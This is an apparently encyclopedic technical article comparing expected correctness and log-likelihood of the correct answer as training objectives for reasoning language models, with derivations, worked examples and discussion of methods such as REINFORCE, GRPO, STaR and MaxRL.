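# Expected correctness and log-likelihood of the correct answer as objectives for training reasoning models

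## The two objectives and the factor that separates them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers train these models largely on questions whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the usual procedure to a loop: take some questions, have the model generate several responses to each, have an outside source mark the responses as good or bad, and adjust the model's parameters based on the marks. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a single reward at the end of each attempt.

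The adjustments in the loop could aim to increase the model's probability of answering correctly, averaged over the questions, or the average logarithm of that probability. For a single question, these objectives are nearly interchangeable because the logarithm is an increasing function. Over many questions, they lead to different adjustments because the logarithm puts far more weight on questions that the model rarely gets right.

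The comparison between the two objectives is older than reasoning models. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) made it in *From Language to Programs* for semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into executable programs. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) applied the log-likelihood objective to chains of thought in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, and Tajwar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* to directly challenge the way most laboratories train models.

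### The pass rate

Given a training question x, also called a prompt, the model samples a chain of thought z with probability m(z | x). A fixed rule, such as reading the contents of the box at the end, extracts the final answer from the chain. A sampled chain and its answer together are called a rollout. A verifier, which can be a program or an answer key, gives the rollout a score r(x, z) of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

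Many chains can lead to the same answer. A model might solve a quadratic equation by factoring or by the formula, and each method comes in countless wordings. The pass rate p(x) is the probability that the verifier marks one rollout correct, so it adds up all the chains that get there:

p(x) = Σ_z m(z | x) · r(x, z)

Suppose only three chains reach the right answer to some prompt, and the model produces them with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Its pass rate on that prompt is 0.5.

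Statisticians call a quantity like z a latent variable because it is an intermediate step that the training data do not record. The data contain the prompt and the correct answer but not the chain. Phan and colleagues apply this view directly to chain-of-thought models. The language model defines a joint distribution over chains and answers, and summing over the chains gives the probability of an answer. There are too many chains to compute this sum in full, so training has to use samples. Even in the small programming language that Guu and colleagues used, one of the three task domains had more than 10^15 well-formed programs.

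The pass rate p applies to a single rollout, while pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a pass rate of 0.01, a hundred rollouts give a 63% chance of at least one success. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), using the observed fraction of successes as p in this formula gives estimates that are consistently too low. The paper's alternative is to generate more than k rollouts, compute the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, are all failures, and subtract that chance from 1.

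### A sum and a product

The expected-correctness objective is the average of p(x) over the prompts. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes it, because when the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward on a prompt is p(x). The log-likelihood objective is the average of log p(x).

Both objectives are easier to interpret as sums, which differ from the averages only by a constant factor. The sum of p is the expected number of prompts the model solves with one attempt at each. The sum of log p is the logarithm of the product of the pass rates. If the attempts are independent, that product is the probability that the model solves every prompt with one attempt at each. Guu and colleagues note that the expected reward on one example equals the probability of its correct answer, and that reinforcement learning optimizes the sum of these probabilities while maximum likelihood optimizes their product.

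The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose there are two prompts, and one model has a pass rate of 0.5 on each. It solves one prompt on average and solves both 25% of the time. A second model, with pass rates of 1 and 0.05, solves 1.05 prompts on average but solves both only 5% of the time. Expected correctness ranks the second model slightly higher, while log-likelihood ranks the first much higher. A single prompt with a pass rate of zero drives the log-likelihood objective to minus infinity, however well the model does on the other prompts, but it lowers the expected number of prompts solved by at most one.

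### The two gradients

Training changes the model's parameters step by step in the direction that increases the objective fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇. The verifier's marks do not depend on the parameters, so differentiating the pass rate only touches the model's own probabilities:

∇p = Σ_z r(x, z) · ∇m(z | x)

This is still no use to someone who can only sample. Averages over samples weight each chain by its probability m, and there is no m in front of the terms of this sum. A line of calculus supplies one. The derivative of log m is ∇m / m, so ∇m = m · ∇log m, and substituting gives

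∇p = Σ_z m(z | x) · r(x, z) · ∇log m(z | x) = E[ r · ∇log m ]

where E stands for the average over rollouts sampled from the model. The vector ∇log m(z | x) is the score function of the rollout, and a small step along it makes that rollout more probable. To estimate ∇p, one samples some rollouts, multiplies each one's score function by its mark, and averages. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, rests on this identity. Its practical attraction is that nobody has to differentiate the verifier. The score function is also a familiar object. It is the gradient that ordinary supervised training would use if the rollout were a text in the training set, which is why Davis and Recht remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs that the model generated itself.

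For the log-likelihood objective, the chain rule gives

∇log p = ∇p / p

provided that p is above zero. The numerator is an average to which only correct rollouts contribute, and the denominator is the probability that a rollout is correct. Dividing one by the other yields the average among correct rollouts alone:

∇log p = E[ ∇log m | r = 1 ]

Tajwar and colleagues state this as a theorem. Phan and colleagues derive the same expression, as do Davis and Recht. So the log-likelihood gradient on a prompt is the average of the score function over correct rollouts, and the expected-correctness gradient is that average multiplied by p.

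In the example with three successful chains, expected correctness multiplies their score functions by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to the pass rate, p = 0.5. Log-likelihood multiplies them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1, as they would at any other pass rate. The proportions among the chains are the same because both objectives depend on the model only through p. Moving probability from a clumsy correct chain to an elegant correct one therefore changes neither p nor the two objectives.

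The proportions can still be very lopsided, since each chain is weighted by its current probability. Guu and colleagues give the example of a program that produces the right result by accident and is 100 times as probable as the program that captures the sentence's meaning. About 99% of the gradient then goes to the accidental program, and taking the logarithm doesn't change that split.

One more property of the score function matters for everything that follows. Its average over all rollouts, correct and incorrect together, is zero. The proof takes one line, because the probabilities of all chains add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

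Σ_z m · ∇log m = Σ_z ∇m = ∇1 = 0

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that subtracting any number that does not depend on the sampled chain from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Such a number is called a baseline and is used to make the gradient estimate less noisy. A rollout's advantage is the number that multiplies its score function in the update. With a pass rate of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.5, a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.5.

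The formula for ∇log p accounts for incorrect rollouts, even though it appears to leave them out, because the scores of all rollouts average to zero. The average score over incorrect rollouts must therefore point in the opposite direction to the average over correct ones, and it is p / (1 − p) times as long. On average, then, pushing down failures moves the model in the same direction as pushing up successes. When successes are rare, though, a typical failure gives very little information about that direction. At a pass rate of 0.01, the average score over failures is only 1/99 as long as the average over successes.

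### Weights across prompts

Both gradients are averages over prompts of w(p) · ∇p, where the prompt weight w(p) is 1 for expected correctness and 1/p for log-likelihood. On a single prompt, the weight is a positive number, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. Davis and Recht make the more general point that, with only one question in the training set, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem. With several prompts, the gradients add up to one update of shared parameters, so the relative weights help determine the update's direction.

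Take prompt A with a pass rate of 0.5 and prompt B with a pass rate of 0.01.

| | Prompt A (p = 0.5) | Prompt B (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of ∇p, expected correctness | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier of ∇p, log-likelihood | 2 | 100 |
| Multiplier of the average score over correct rollouts, expected correctness | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Multiplier of the average score over correct rollouts, log-likelihood | 1 | 1 |

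Under expected correctness, an extra percentage point of pass rate is worth the same on either prompt. Under log-likelihood, a very small gain on B is worth 50 times as much as an equal gain on A. This advantage shrinks as B improves, because a prompt's weight falls as its pass rate rises. Equal proportional improvements add equal amounts to the log-likelihood. Taking B from 0.01 to 0.02 adds log 2, about 0.69, and so does taking A from 0.5 to 1. Under expected correctness, those two changes count as 0.01 and 0.5.

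A prompt's effect on the update depends on both its weight and the size of ∇p, which measures how sensitive its pass rate is to the parameters, as Zheng (2026) points out in *RL2ML*. B's weight of 100 therefore doesn't imply that B dominates training under log-likelihood. ∇p contains a factor of p, so it tends to be small on prompts that the model rarely solves. If the average scores over correct rollouts have the same norm on A and B, then B's contribution to the gradient is as large as A's under log-likelihood and one fiftieth as large under expected correctness.

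The same factor can therefore be seen as adding weight or as undoing a reduction in weight, depending on which objective one starts from. Phan and colleagues start from log-likelihood and describe the expected-correctness gradient as the log-likelihood gradient scaled down by p. Tajwar and colleagues start from expected correctness and describe 1/p as a reweighting that puts more emphasis on hard prompts. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, and the algebra gives no reason to treat either objective as the default.

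GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives hard prompts a weight between 1 and 1/p. Using the weight 1/p exactly requires knowing the pass rate, which can only be estimated from samples during training. Tajwar and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt when they trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On a prompt like B, 85% of such groups contain no correct rollout, so there is no successful score function to average, whatever weight the objective assigns. Their method, MaxRL, therefore approaches the log-likelihood objective only as the number of rollouts grows.

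## The case for maximizing the logarithm

### Questions that drop out of training

Phan and colleagues argue for the logarithm while explaining a flaw in STaR, the self-taught reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. STaR has a language model write a chain of thought for every training question, keeps the chains that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the model on those, and starts over. If the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the answer and prompts it for a chain that leads there. When Phan and colleagues trained a model this way, some questions dropped out of the training set because the model could not produce a valid chain for them. By the end, this was true of about 8% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks for language models, and about 20% of those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

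They trace this to the objective. Read as an approximate policy-gradient method, STaR minimizes the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − p, so it follows the gradient of p, which is p · ∇log p. The factor p reflects how often a question supplies a correct chain. If STaR samples one chain per question in each round, a question with a pass rate of 0.01 adds a chain to the fine-tuning set in only about one round out of a hundred. Its pass rate therefore hardly changes, and it remains just as unlikely to add one in the next round. Phan and colleagues write that the model may "give up" on questions it cannot yet solve, and they count this as one argument for maximizing log-likelihoods, where the factor p cancels.

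The algebra is sound, but the STaR result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. TRICE, the log-likelihood method that Phan and colleagues propose instead, left fewer than 2% of the training questions without a valid chain, but it differs from STaR in more than the objective. STaR decodes greedily, taking the most probable next token at every step, so a question with a pass rate of 0.3 yields no correct chain if the greedy chain is wrong. STaR also runs many training steps on one fixed set of chains. By the end of its last round on BIG-Bench Hard, the training loss for entire chains was below 0.01 on 19 of the 27 tasks, so the model had practically memorized them, as Phan and colleagues themselves describe. It would write the same chains in the next round and leave the same questions without a correct one. The comparison makes it plausible that a method can permanently lose hard questions,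 but it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the factor p.

### Reinforcement learning as a workaround

Tajwar and colleagues argue more broadly that a model has some probability of answering each checkable question correctly, and that this probability is a likelihood developers could maximize. In most of machine learning, developers who have such a probability maximize its logarithm. With reasoning models they usually don't, because the model samples a text before it answers, and they cannot differentiate through a sampled text and a verifier as they can through the layers of a network. On this account, the field took up reinforcement learning to get around that obstacle and adopted the average pass rate as part of the method, although nobody had shown that it was the better goal. In a lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tajwar and colleagues write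 that this fallback "quietly settles for less", since it favors easy problems and neglects the hard ones, where they think most of the learning lies.

Proponents use image classification as an example of what developers would do if they could easily compute p, the probability of the correct answer. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, so p can be read off directly. The cross-entropy loss is −log p averaged over the images. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives this loss by starting with accuracy as the reward and treating the label as an action, which gives the sum of ∇p over the images as the policy gradient. It then replaces p with log p to recover cross-entropy. Both objectives take the same amount of computation here, and cross-entropy became the standard.

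The textbook justifies replacing the probability with its logarithm by noting that the logarithm is monotonic, so the global optimum stays the same. With many images, this holds if some parameter setting gives every correct label a probability of 1. Otherwise, the sum of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms can have different optima.

Tajwar and colleagues list several reasons why machine learning settled on cross-entropy, some of which apply to reasoning models better than others. One is that cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show a dog and 30% show a wolf, and the classifier cannot tell them apart. Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. Expected correctness is 0.7p + 0.3(1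 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives "dog", and it is highest at p = 1. This is a good reason to prefer cross-entropy for calibrated probabilities, but a mathematics problem with a single right answer has no such split, so both objectives push the probability of that answer toward 1.

Maximum likelihood is also statistically efficient, meaning that under standard assumptions it makes the best use of a large sample when estimating a model's parameters. One of these assumptions is that the model can represent the process that produced the data, which is hard to check for a language model writing proofs. The simplest reason, and the one that carries over best, is that cross-entropy concentrates the gradient on examples to which the model gives a low probability, through the same factor 1/p.

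Tajwar and colleagues also point out that log-likelihood training has reliably turned larger models, more data and more computation into better performance, though they acknowledge that models trained this way can overfit and become miscalibrated, and that the loss has no upper bound. Language models learn to predict text by minimizing cross-entropy before any reinforcement learning begins. But this track record comes from settings where the training data contain the target. A classifier that gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.001 still gets an exact gradient for that image at every step, whereas a reasoning model with the same chance of success must first sample a correct answer.

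### The logarithm as a sum over attempts

The most distinctive part of the argument is a series that connects the logarithm to pass@k. Write q = 1 − p for the probability that a rollout fails. For q below 1, the geometric series gives

1 / (1 − q) = 1 + q + q² + q³ + …

Integrating both sides from 0 to q gives −log(1 − q) = q + q²/2 + q³/3 + …, and since 1 − q is p,

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

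Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent rollouts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. The log-likelihood of a prompt is therefore a weighted sum of failure probabilities, with a minus sign: the chance of failing once, plus half the chance of failing twice in a row, plus a third of the chance of failing three times in a row, and so on. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k

We can check this by differentiating. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p. Dividing by k leaves (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, and summing this geometric series over all k ≥ 1 gives ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p.

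The first term, k = 1, is ∇pass@1, or ∇p, which is the expected-correctness gradient. Tajwar and colleagues therefore say that reinforcement learning optimizes a first-order approximation of the maximum likelihood objective. The terms it leaves out matter most for rarely solved prompts. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, a hundred attempts are almost certain to include a success already, so the k = 100 term is practically zero. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts can still rise considerably, and the same term contributes 0.37 · ∇p. Tajwar and colleagues say on the project's web page that the higher-order terms represent rare successes.

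Stopping the series after T terms gives an objective between expected correctness and log-likelihood, with prompt weight (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p. This weight is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows. The numerator is pass@T, so the first T terms contain a fraction pass@T of the full log-likelihood gradient. At a pass rate of 0.01, that fraction is 1% with one term and about 15% with 16.

| Pass rate | log p | First-order approximation, p − 1 | Share of the gradient in the first term |
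|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.100 | 90% |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.500 | 50% |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −0.990 | 1% |
| 0.001 | −6.908 | −0.999 | 0.1% |

The series is an expansion around p = 1, where the model always succeeds. Its first term, expected correctness, approximates log-likelihood well near that point but very poorly when p is small, which is the case the whole argument depends on. At a pass rate of 0.001, the first term supplies only 0.1% of the log-likelihood gradient. This share, listed in the last column, is the same factor p from which Phan and colleagues started. The series shows in detail what this factor leaves out, but it isn't a second, independent reason to object to it.

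Nor does being the first term of a series make an objective inferior. The relation runs in both directions. Since p is the exponential of log p,

p = 1 + log p + (log p)² / 2 + …

and apart from the constant, the first term is log p. Someone who took expected correctness as the real goal could say, just as correctly, that maximum likelihood optimizes a first-order approximation of it. Which objective counts as the target and which as the approximation depends on which one a person wanted in the first place, and the series can't decide that. What it does supply is an exact relation between the objectives and a graded family of compromises between them. For a developer who already cares about solving a problem within many attempts, it also shows that the log-likelihood gradient includes every pass@k, with weights that fall as 1/k.

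### How long a hard prompt takes to learn

The give-up argument is about speed, so one can test it by following a single prompt through training. The calculation here is this reference's own. It assumes a model with one parameter θ, whose pass rate is the sigmoid of θ, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). A pass rate of 0.001 corresponds to θ = −6.9, and a pass rate of 0.5 to θ = 0. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, θ moves at a speed of w(p) · p(1 − p), where w(p) is the prompt weight. One unit of time is then one step at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred steps at 0.01.

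For expected correctness, w is 1 and the speed is p(1 − p). For log-likelihood, w is 1/p and the speed is 1 − p. GRPO in its idealized form, with the exact standard deviation in place of an estimate from samples, has w = 1/√(p(1 − p)) and a speed of √(p(1 − p)). At the start, where p = 0.001, these speeds are about 0.001, 1 and 0.03. The time to reach p = 0.5 is the integral of 1/speed over θ, and it has a closed form in each case. With R = (1 − p₀)/p₀ for the odds against success at the starting pass rate p₀, the times are

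- R − 1/R + 2 log R for expected correctness,
- 2(√R − 1/√R) for idealized GRPO,
- log R + 1 − 1/R for log-likelihood.

| Starting pass rate | Expected correctness | Idealized GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 200 | 10.2 |

For small starting pass rates p₀, the time grows as 1/p₀ under expected correctness, as 2/√p₀ under GRPO, and as log(1/p₀) under log-likelihood. A prompt with a starting pass rate ten times lower takes about ten times as long under expected correctness, but only about 2.3 units longer under log-likelihood. Under expected correctness, nearly all the time is spent at low pass rates. Going from a pass rate of 0.001 to 0.002 takes 501 of the 1,013 units, because the gradient is proportional to the pass rate, which is still very small. Under log-likelihood, that doubling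 takes 0.7 units, and so does the next.

The logarithm speeds up learning at low pass rates but helps very little once the prompt is no longer hard. Going from a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 108 units with expected correctness and 103 with log-likelihood. GRPO takes only 20 because its weight rises again on easy prompts.

Under expected correctness the prompt is eventually learned, but very late, so "give up" is also too strong a phrase. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves something similar for models with a separate parameter for each action. With the true gradient, the shortfall from the best possible expected reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. The constant depends on the problem and the starting point, and a low starting probability makes it large. In practice,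 a prompt that would need a hundred times the training budget is effectively abandoned. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the failure of REINFORCE on an image classifier with 1,000 classes, where an untrained network has a pass rate of about 0.001, to gradients of this size, though they say the cause may be specific to training from scratch.

Research on recommendation systems also supports this point. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2025) study how to learn a better policy from logs of which items a system showed and how users responded. The usual objectives estimate expected reward and are linear in the policy's probabilities. Adapting earlier proofs, they show that on some problems gradient ascent on such an objective stays stuck in a poor region for a number of steps on the order of the number of available actions. An initially uniform policy over a million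 items gives the best one a probability of one in a million, so this delay matches the growth with 1/p₀ in the table. The number of poor local maxima can also grow exponentially with the number of actions.

Aouali and Sakhi then study objectives that weight the log-probability of each logged action by its reward. For a softmax policy whose scores are linear in the parameters, these objectives are concave, so they have no poor local maxima. In experiments on catalogues of 60,000 to a million items, an objective's ease of optimization predicted the quality of the learned policy better than its accuracy in estimating the policy's value did.

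The concavity result concerns the log-probability of one recorded action and does not extend to chains of thought, even for a linear model. A reasoning model's pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of many chains, and the logarithm of that sum is not concave in general. The recommendation logs also already contain the rewarded actions, whereas a reasoning model has to generate its own successes.

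The one-parameter calculation follows only one prompt, which limits what it proves about the logarithm. The log-likelihood run is identical to an expected-correctness run whose learning rate is always 1/p, so a developer with one prompt could get the same speed by starting with a high learning rate and lowering it as the pass rate rises. But no single learning rate works for thousands of prompts at different pass rates, because one high enough for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 would be far too high for a prompt at 0.5. The advantage the calculation does support is that the weight 1/p gives each prompt its own learning rate.

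The other limit is the assumption of exact gradients. At a pass rate of 0.001, 98.4% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success, and as Phan and colleagues note for their own sampler, it takes 1/p proposals on average to get a correct chain. Suppose the model draws rollouts for a single prompt one at a time. REINFORCE without a baseline does nothing after a failure and takes a step along the score function after a success. Tajwar and colleagues mention a version of maximum likelihood that samples until it succeeds and then takes a step along the score function of that success. On one prompt, these are the same algorithm, so neither needs fewer rollouts. The 128-fold gap between 1,013 and 7.9 is in the number of updates. It becomes a gap in rollouts when both methods draw groups large enough to contain a success nearly every time, which at this pass rate means several thousand rollouts per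 update.

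## The case for maximizing expected correctness

Someone who asks a finished model one question wants the answer to be right, whereas the argument for the logarithm is mostly about how training treats hard prompts. If users' questions resemble the training prompts, the chance of a right answer is the average pass rate, so such a user would want developers to maximize expected correctness. Accuracy benchmarks also estimate expected correctness. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a model with an average pass rate of 0.7 gets 350 right on average, with one attempt at each.

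A system can't always make more attempts. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) list the usual obstacles: limits on time and cost, prompts with no reliable verifier, and the need for a dependable first answer even when the system can retry. The lack of a verifier matters most, because one correct answer among a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

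Expected correctness is also bounded, while the logarithm can fall without limit. Suppose the pass rate p on one prompt falls from 0.01 to one in a million. A user who makes a single attempt would hardly notice, since the model nearly always failed on that prompt anyway. But log p falls by 9.2, slightly more than the combined fall in log p if 13 other prompts dropped from a pass rate of 1 to 0.5.

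Log-likelihood can't rank two models that each have a prompt with a pass rate of zero, because both score minus infinity. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so a pass rate of exactly zero suggests a cause other than difficulty, such as an answer key that the verifier can't parse or a length limit that cuts off every solution. This objection applies more to exact log-likelihood than to the objectives developers train on. If the series for log p stops after 16 terms, for example, its lowest possible value is −3.38.

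Expected correctness is also easier to measure than log-likelihood. One rollout per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average pass rate. If p is the model's pass rate on a prompt, no fixed number of rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of log p, because the expected value of any function of the success count is a polynomial in p, and log p is not a polynomial.

### Whether log p is a likelihood

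Davis and Recht consider training on any increasing function of the pass rate, a family that includes both objectives, and see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the pass rate itself. If the model is flexible enough to reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, all of these functions have the same best solution. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice can then affect only the path that training takes. This puts the burden of proof on those who favor the logarithm, but it isn't an argument that the pass rate is a better objective, and Davis and Recht expect the best choice to vary by task.

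Davis and Recht also object to the name "maximum likelihood". In supervised learning, the data contain a particular output for each input, and the log-likelihood is the log-probability of that output. A reasoning model can answer a prompt correctly in many ways, and the data don't specify one. Davis and Recht argue that log p, the logarithm of the total probability of all correct responses, can't naturally be interpreted as maximum likelihood unless only one response is correct. They think it is closer to classification with several correct labels.

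*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* implicitly replies by treating the chain of thought as a latent variable, applying the likelihood only to the final answer, and counting equivalent answers as the same. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as the output. A problem whose answer is 42 has countless correct outputs if the output is the whole text the model writes, but only one if it is the final boxed number. In the second case, the exception that Davis and Recht allow applies.

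Some tasks have several correct outputs even on this narrower reading. Tajwar and colleagues trained one model on mazes that could have more than one valid path, and many different programs can pass the same tests. For such tasks, the reply must be that the observation is the event "correct", which has probability p however many outputs qualify. Statisticians routinely use likelihoods of this kind. In a medical trial, for example, a patient who is still alive when the study ends contributes the probability of surviving at least that long to the likelihood, because the date of death is unknown.

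So log p is the log-likelihood of a well-defined event. In the trial, someone observed that the patient survived, but in training, nobody observed the model succeeding on every prompt. If 1 of 100 rollouts is correct, the likelihood of the verifier's actual marks is proportional to p(1 − p)^99. This is highest at p = 0.01, so fitting those marks would give no reason to raise the pass rate. Maximizing log p instead amounts to fitting an imaginary data set with one attempt per prompt, all of them successful. That data set reasonably describes what developers want, but they chose it rather than observed it.

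The reply works best for problems with an answer key, where the recorded answer plays the same role as an image's label and maximum likelihood is an accurate name. But the two objectives differ in how much accuracy on one prompt they give up for progress on another, and a developer can't determine the right tradeoff from the name.

### A trade-off between two prompts

In an example constructed for this reference, a model of limited capacity has pass rates of 0.90 and 0.01 on two prompts, and a training step could change them to 0.60 and 0.02. The change would raise the total log-likelihood by 0.29, because doubling the second pass rate adds 0.69 and cutting the first by a third subtracts only 0.41. But it would lower expected correctness. If a thousand people asked each question once, on average 300 fewer would get a correct answer to the first and 10 more would get one to the second.

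| | Pass rates 0.90 and 0.01 | Pass rates 0.60 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number solved, one attempt each | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Sum of logs | −4.71 | −4.42 |
| Chance of solving both, one attempt each | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Expected number solved, four attempts each | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Expected number solved, a hundred attempts each | 1.63 | 1.87 |

A user might want this preference for proportional gains in two situations. One is when the parts of a task must all succeed, as in a proof whose lemmas the model attempts once each. The change raises the chance of solving every part from 0.9% to 1.2%. The other is when the user can sample repeatedly and has a verifier to pick out the successes. With up to three attempts per prompt, the original model still solves more prompts on average, but with four or more, the changed model does. At a hundred attempts, the loss on the first prompt no longer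 matters, and the gain on the second is considerable.

A student using the model as a tutor is in neither situation. For that student, the change makes a good answer to one question much less likely and raises the chance of a correct answer to another by only one percentage point, which leaves the model useless on that question.

Such trade-offs can occur only if improving one prompt makes another worse, which Barakat and colleagues call negative prompt interference. To measure it, they take the inner product of each prompt's ∇p with the average ∇p over all prompts. If this agreement score is negative, a small step along that prompt's gradient raises its own pass rate but lowers the average one. A small step along a reweighted gradient changes the average pass rate in proportion to the average product of weight and agreement score. With equal weights, the average product can't be negative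 because it is the squared length of the average gradient. It becomes negative only if prompts with negative scores get enough extra weight. Barakat and colleagues derive this for pass@k, but the same algebra holds for the weight 1/p.

To find out whether language models behave this way, they built a set of 86 hard and 464 easy competition problems, leaving out those of medium difficulty. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average agreement score on this set was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 for 500 steps and tested it on 500 held-out problems. Over five runs, pass@8 rose on average from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

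This is a real case of training that makes a model better with eight attempts and worse with one, but it is less clear how much it counts against log-likelihood. The pass@8 weight, 8(1 − p)^7, is about 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.01 but less than a millionth at 0.9, so training on pass@8 practically ignores prompts that the model already solves. The log-likelihood weights at those pass rates are 100 and 1.1. Hard prompts still count for much more, but easy prompts keep some influence, which should better protect performance on them. The result makes the two-prompt example plausible but doesn't show that training on log p would have the same effect.

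### The goal and the training objective

Someone can accept all of this and still train on log-likelihood, because the training objective doesn't have to be the goal. People judge image classifiers by accuracy but train them on cross-entropy, a surrogate objective that is easier to optimize. The usual explanation is that accuracy has no useful gradient, because it depends only on whether the correct label ranks first, and a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't affect that.

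That explanation doesn't cover expected accuracy, the average probability of the correct label, which changes smoothly with the parameters but isn't normally used to train classifiers either. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) studied the problems with this objective in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*. They proved that expected reward can have plateaus far from the best solution and, in the worst case, exponentially many local optima, even when the reward of every action is known. On their conference poster, they report that training on the log-probability gives better expected accuracy than training on expected accuracy itself, even on the training data. Better generalization can't explain an advantage on the training data, so the difference must come from the optimization.

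The poster also describes the log-likelihood as calibrated, meaning that a model close enough to the best possible log-likelihood is also close to the best possible expected accuracy. For pass rates, this follows from the inequality log p ≤ p − 1, which implies that the average pass rate is at least 1 plus the average of log p. An average log of −0.05 therefore guarantees an average pass rate of at least 0.95. This bound is useful only when the model can solve nearly every prompt. At pass rates of 0.60 and 0.02, the average log is −2.2, so the bound guarantees only that the average pass rate is above −1.2, which is true of any pass rates. Calibration therefore doesn't rule out the two-prompt trade-off.

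### Plateaus of the softmax policy gradient

The plateaus come from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When training follows the exact gradient of expected reward and each action has its own score, an action's score changes in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. The score of a good action therefore rises slowly when its probability is low.

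Mei and colleagues illustrate how bad this can get with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. The average reward at the swapped start is about 0.15, so both good actions are much better than average, but the second is five times as probable, and its score rises more than four times as fast. It soon becomes by far the most probable action, which raises the average reward toward 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1 better than average, and the update to its score multiplies this small margin by a very small probability.

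When a verifier gives only marks of 1 and 0, a single prompt has no second-best action where training can stall, but an average over many prompts can have one. In another of this reference's own calculations, a model chooses between two strategies with the same probabilities on every prompt. A careful strategy solves every prompt, and a shortcut solves 90% of them. If s is the probability of the careful strategy, the pass rate is s on the 10% of prompts where the shortcut fails and 1 on the rest. The gradient with respect to the careful strategy's score is 0.1 · s(1 − s) under expected correctness and 0.1 · (1 − s) under log-likelihood. Both objectives are highest at s = 1, but at s = 0.001 the log-likelihood gradient is a thousand times as large. Even someone who cares only about average accuracy would therefore have good reason to train on log-likelihood here.

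In the worst known cases, convergence is much slower for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the number of training steps needed for even moderate accuracy grows faster than exponentially with the effective length of the sequence, even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities for all actions. These problems prove that severe plateaus exist, but they are artificial and have separate parameters for every situation, so language models may not often encounter such plateaus.

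Methods besides taking the logarithm can get training off a plateau. Mei and colleagues analyze an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The bonus speeds up convergence but shifts the optimum, so one of their proposals is to use it first and then turn it off. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) keeps the policy class the same but changes the update, scaling each gradient term using the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal (which is larger for less probable actions). A developer could also use the logarithm temporarily, training on log p while many pass rates are low and then switching to expected correctness.

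The experiment by Tajwar and colleagues in which REINFORCE failed to train an image classifier is also relevant to the surrogate argument. Cross-entropy steadily improved pass@1, and MaxRL, which learned from the same kind of sampled successes as REINFORCE, came close to cross-entropy when it had enough rollouts. Since pass@1 is expected correctness, training on the logarithm raised expected correctness more in this experiment than training on expected correctness itself. However, a pretrained language model starts from a better position than this classifier did, because it already solves many of its training prompts.

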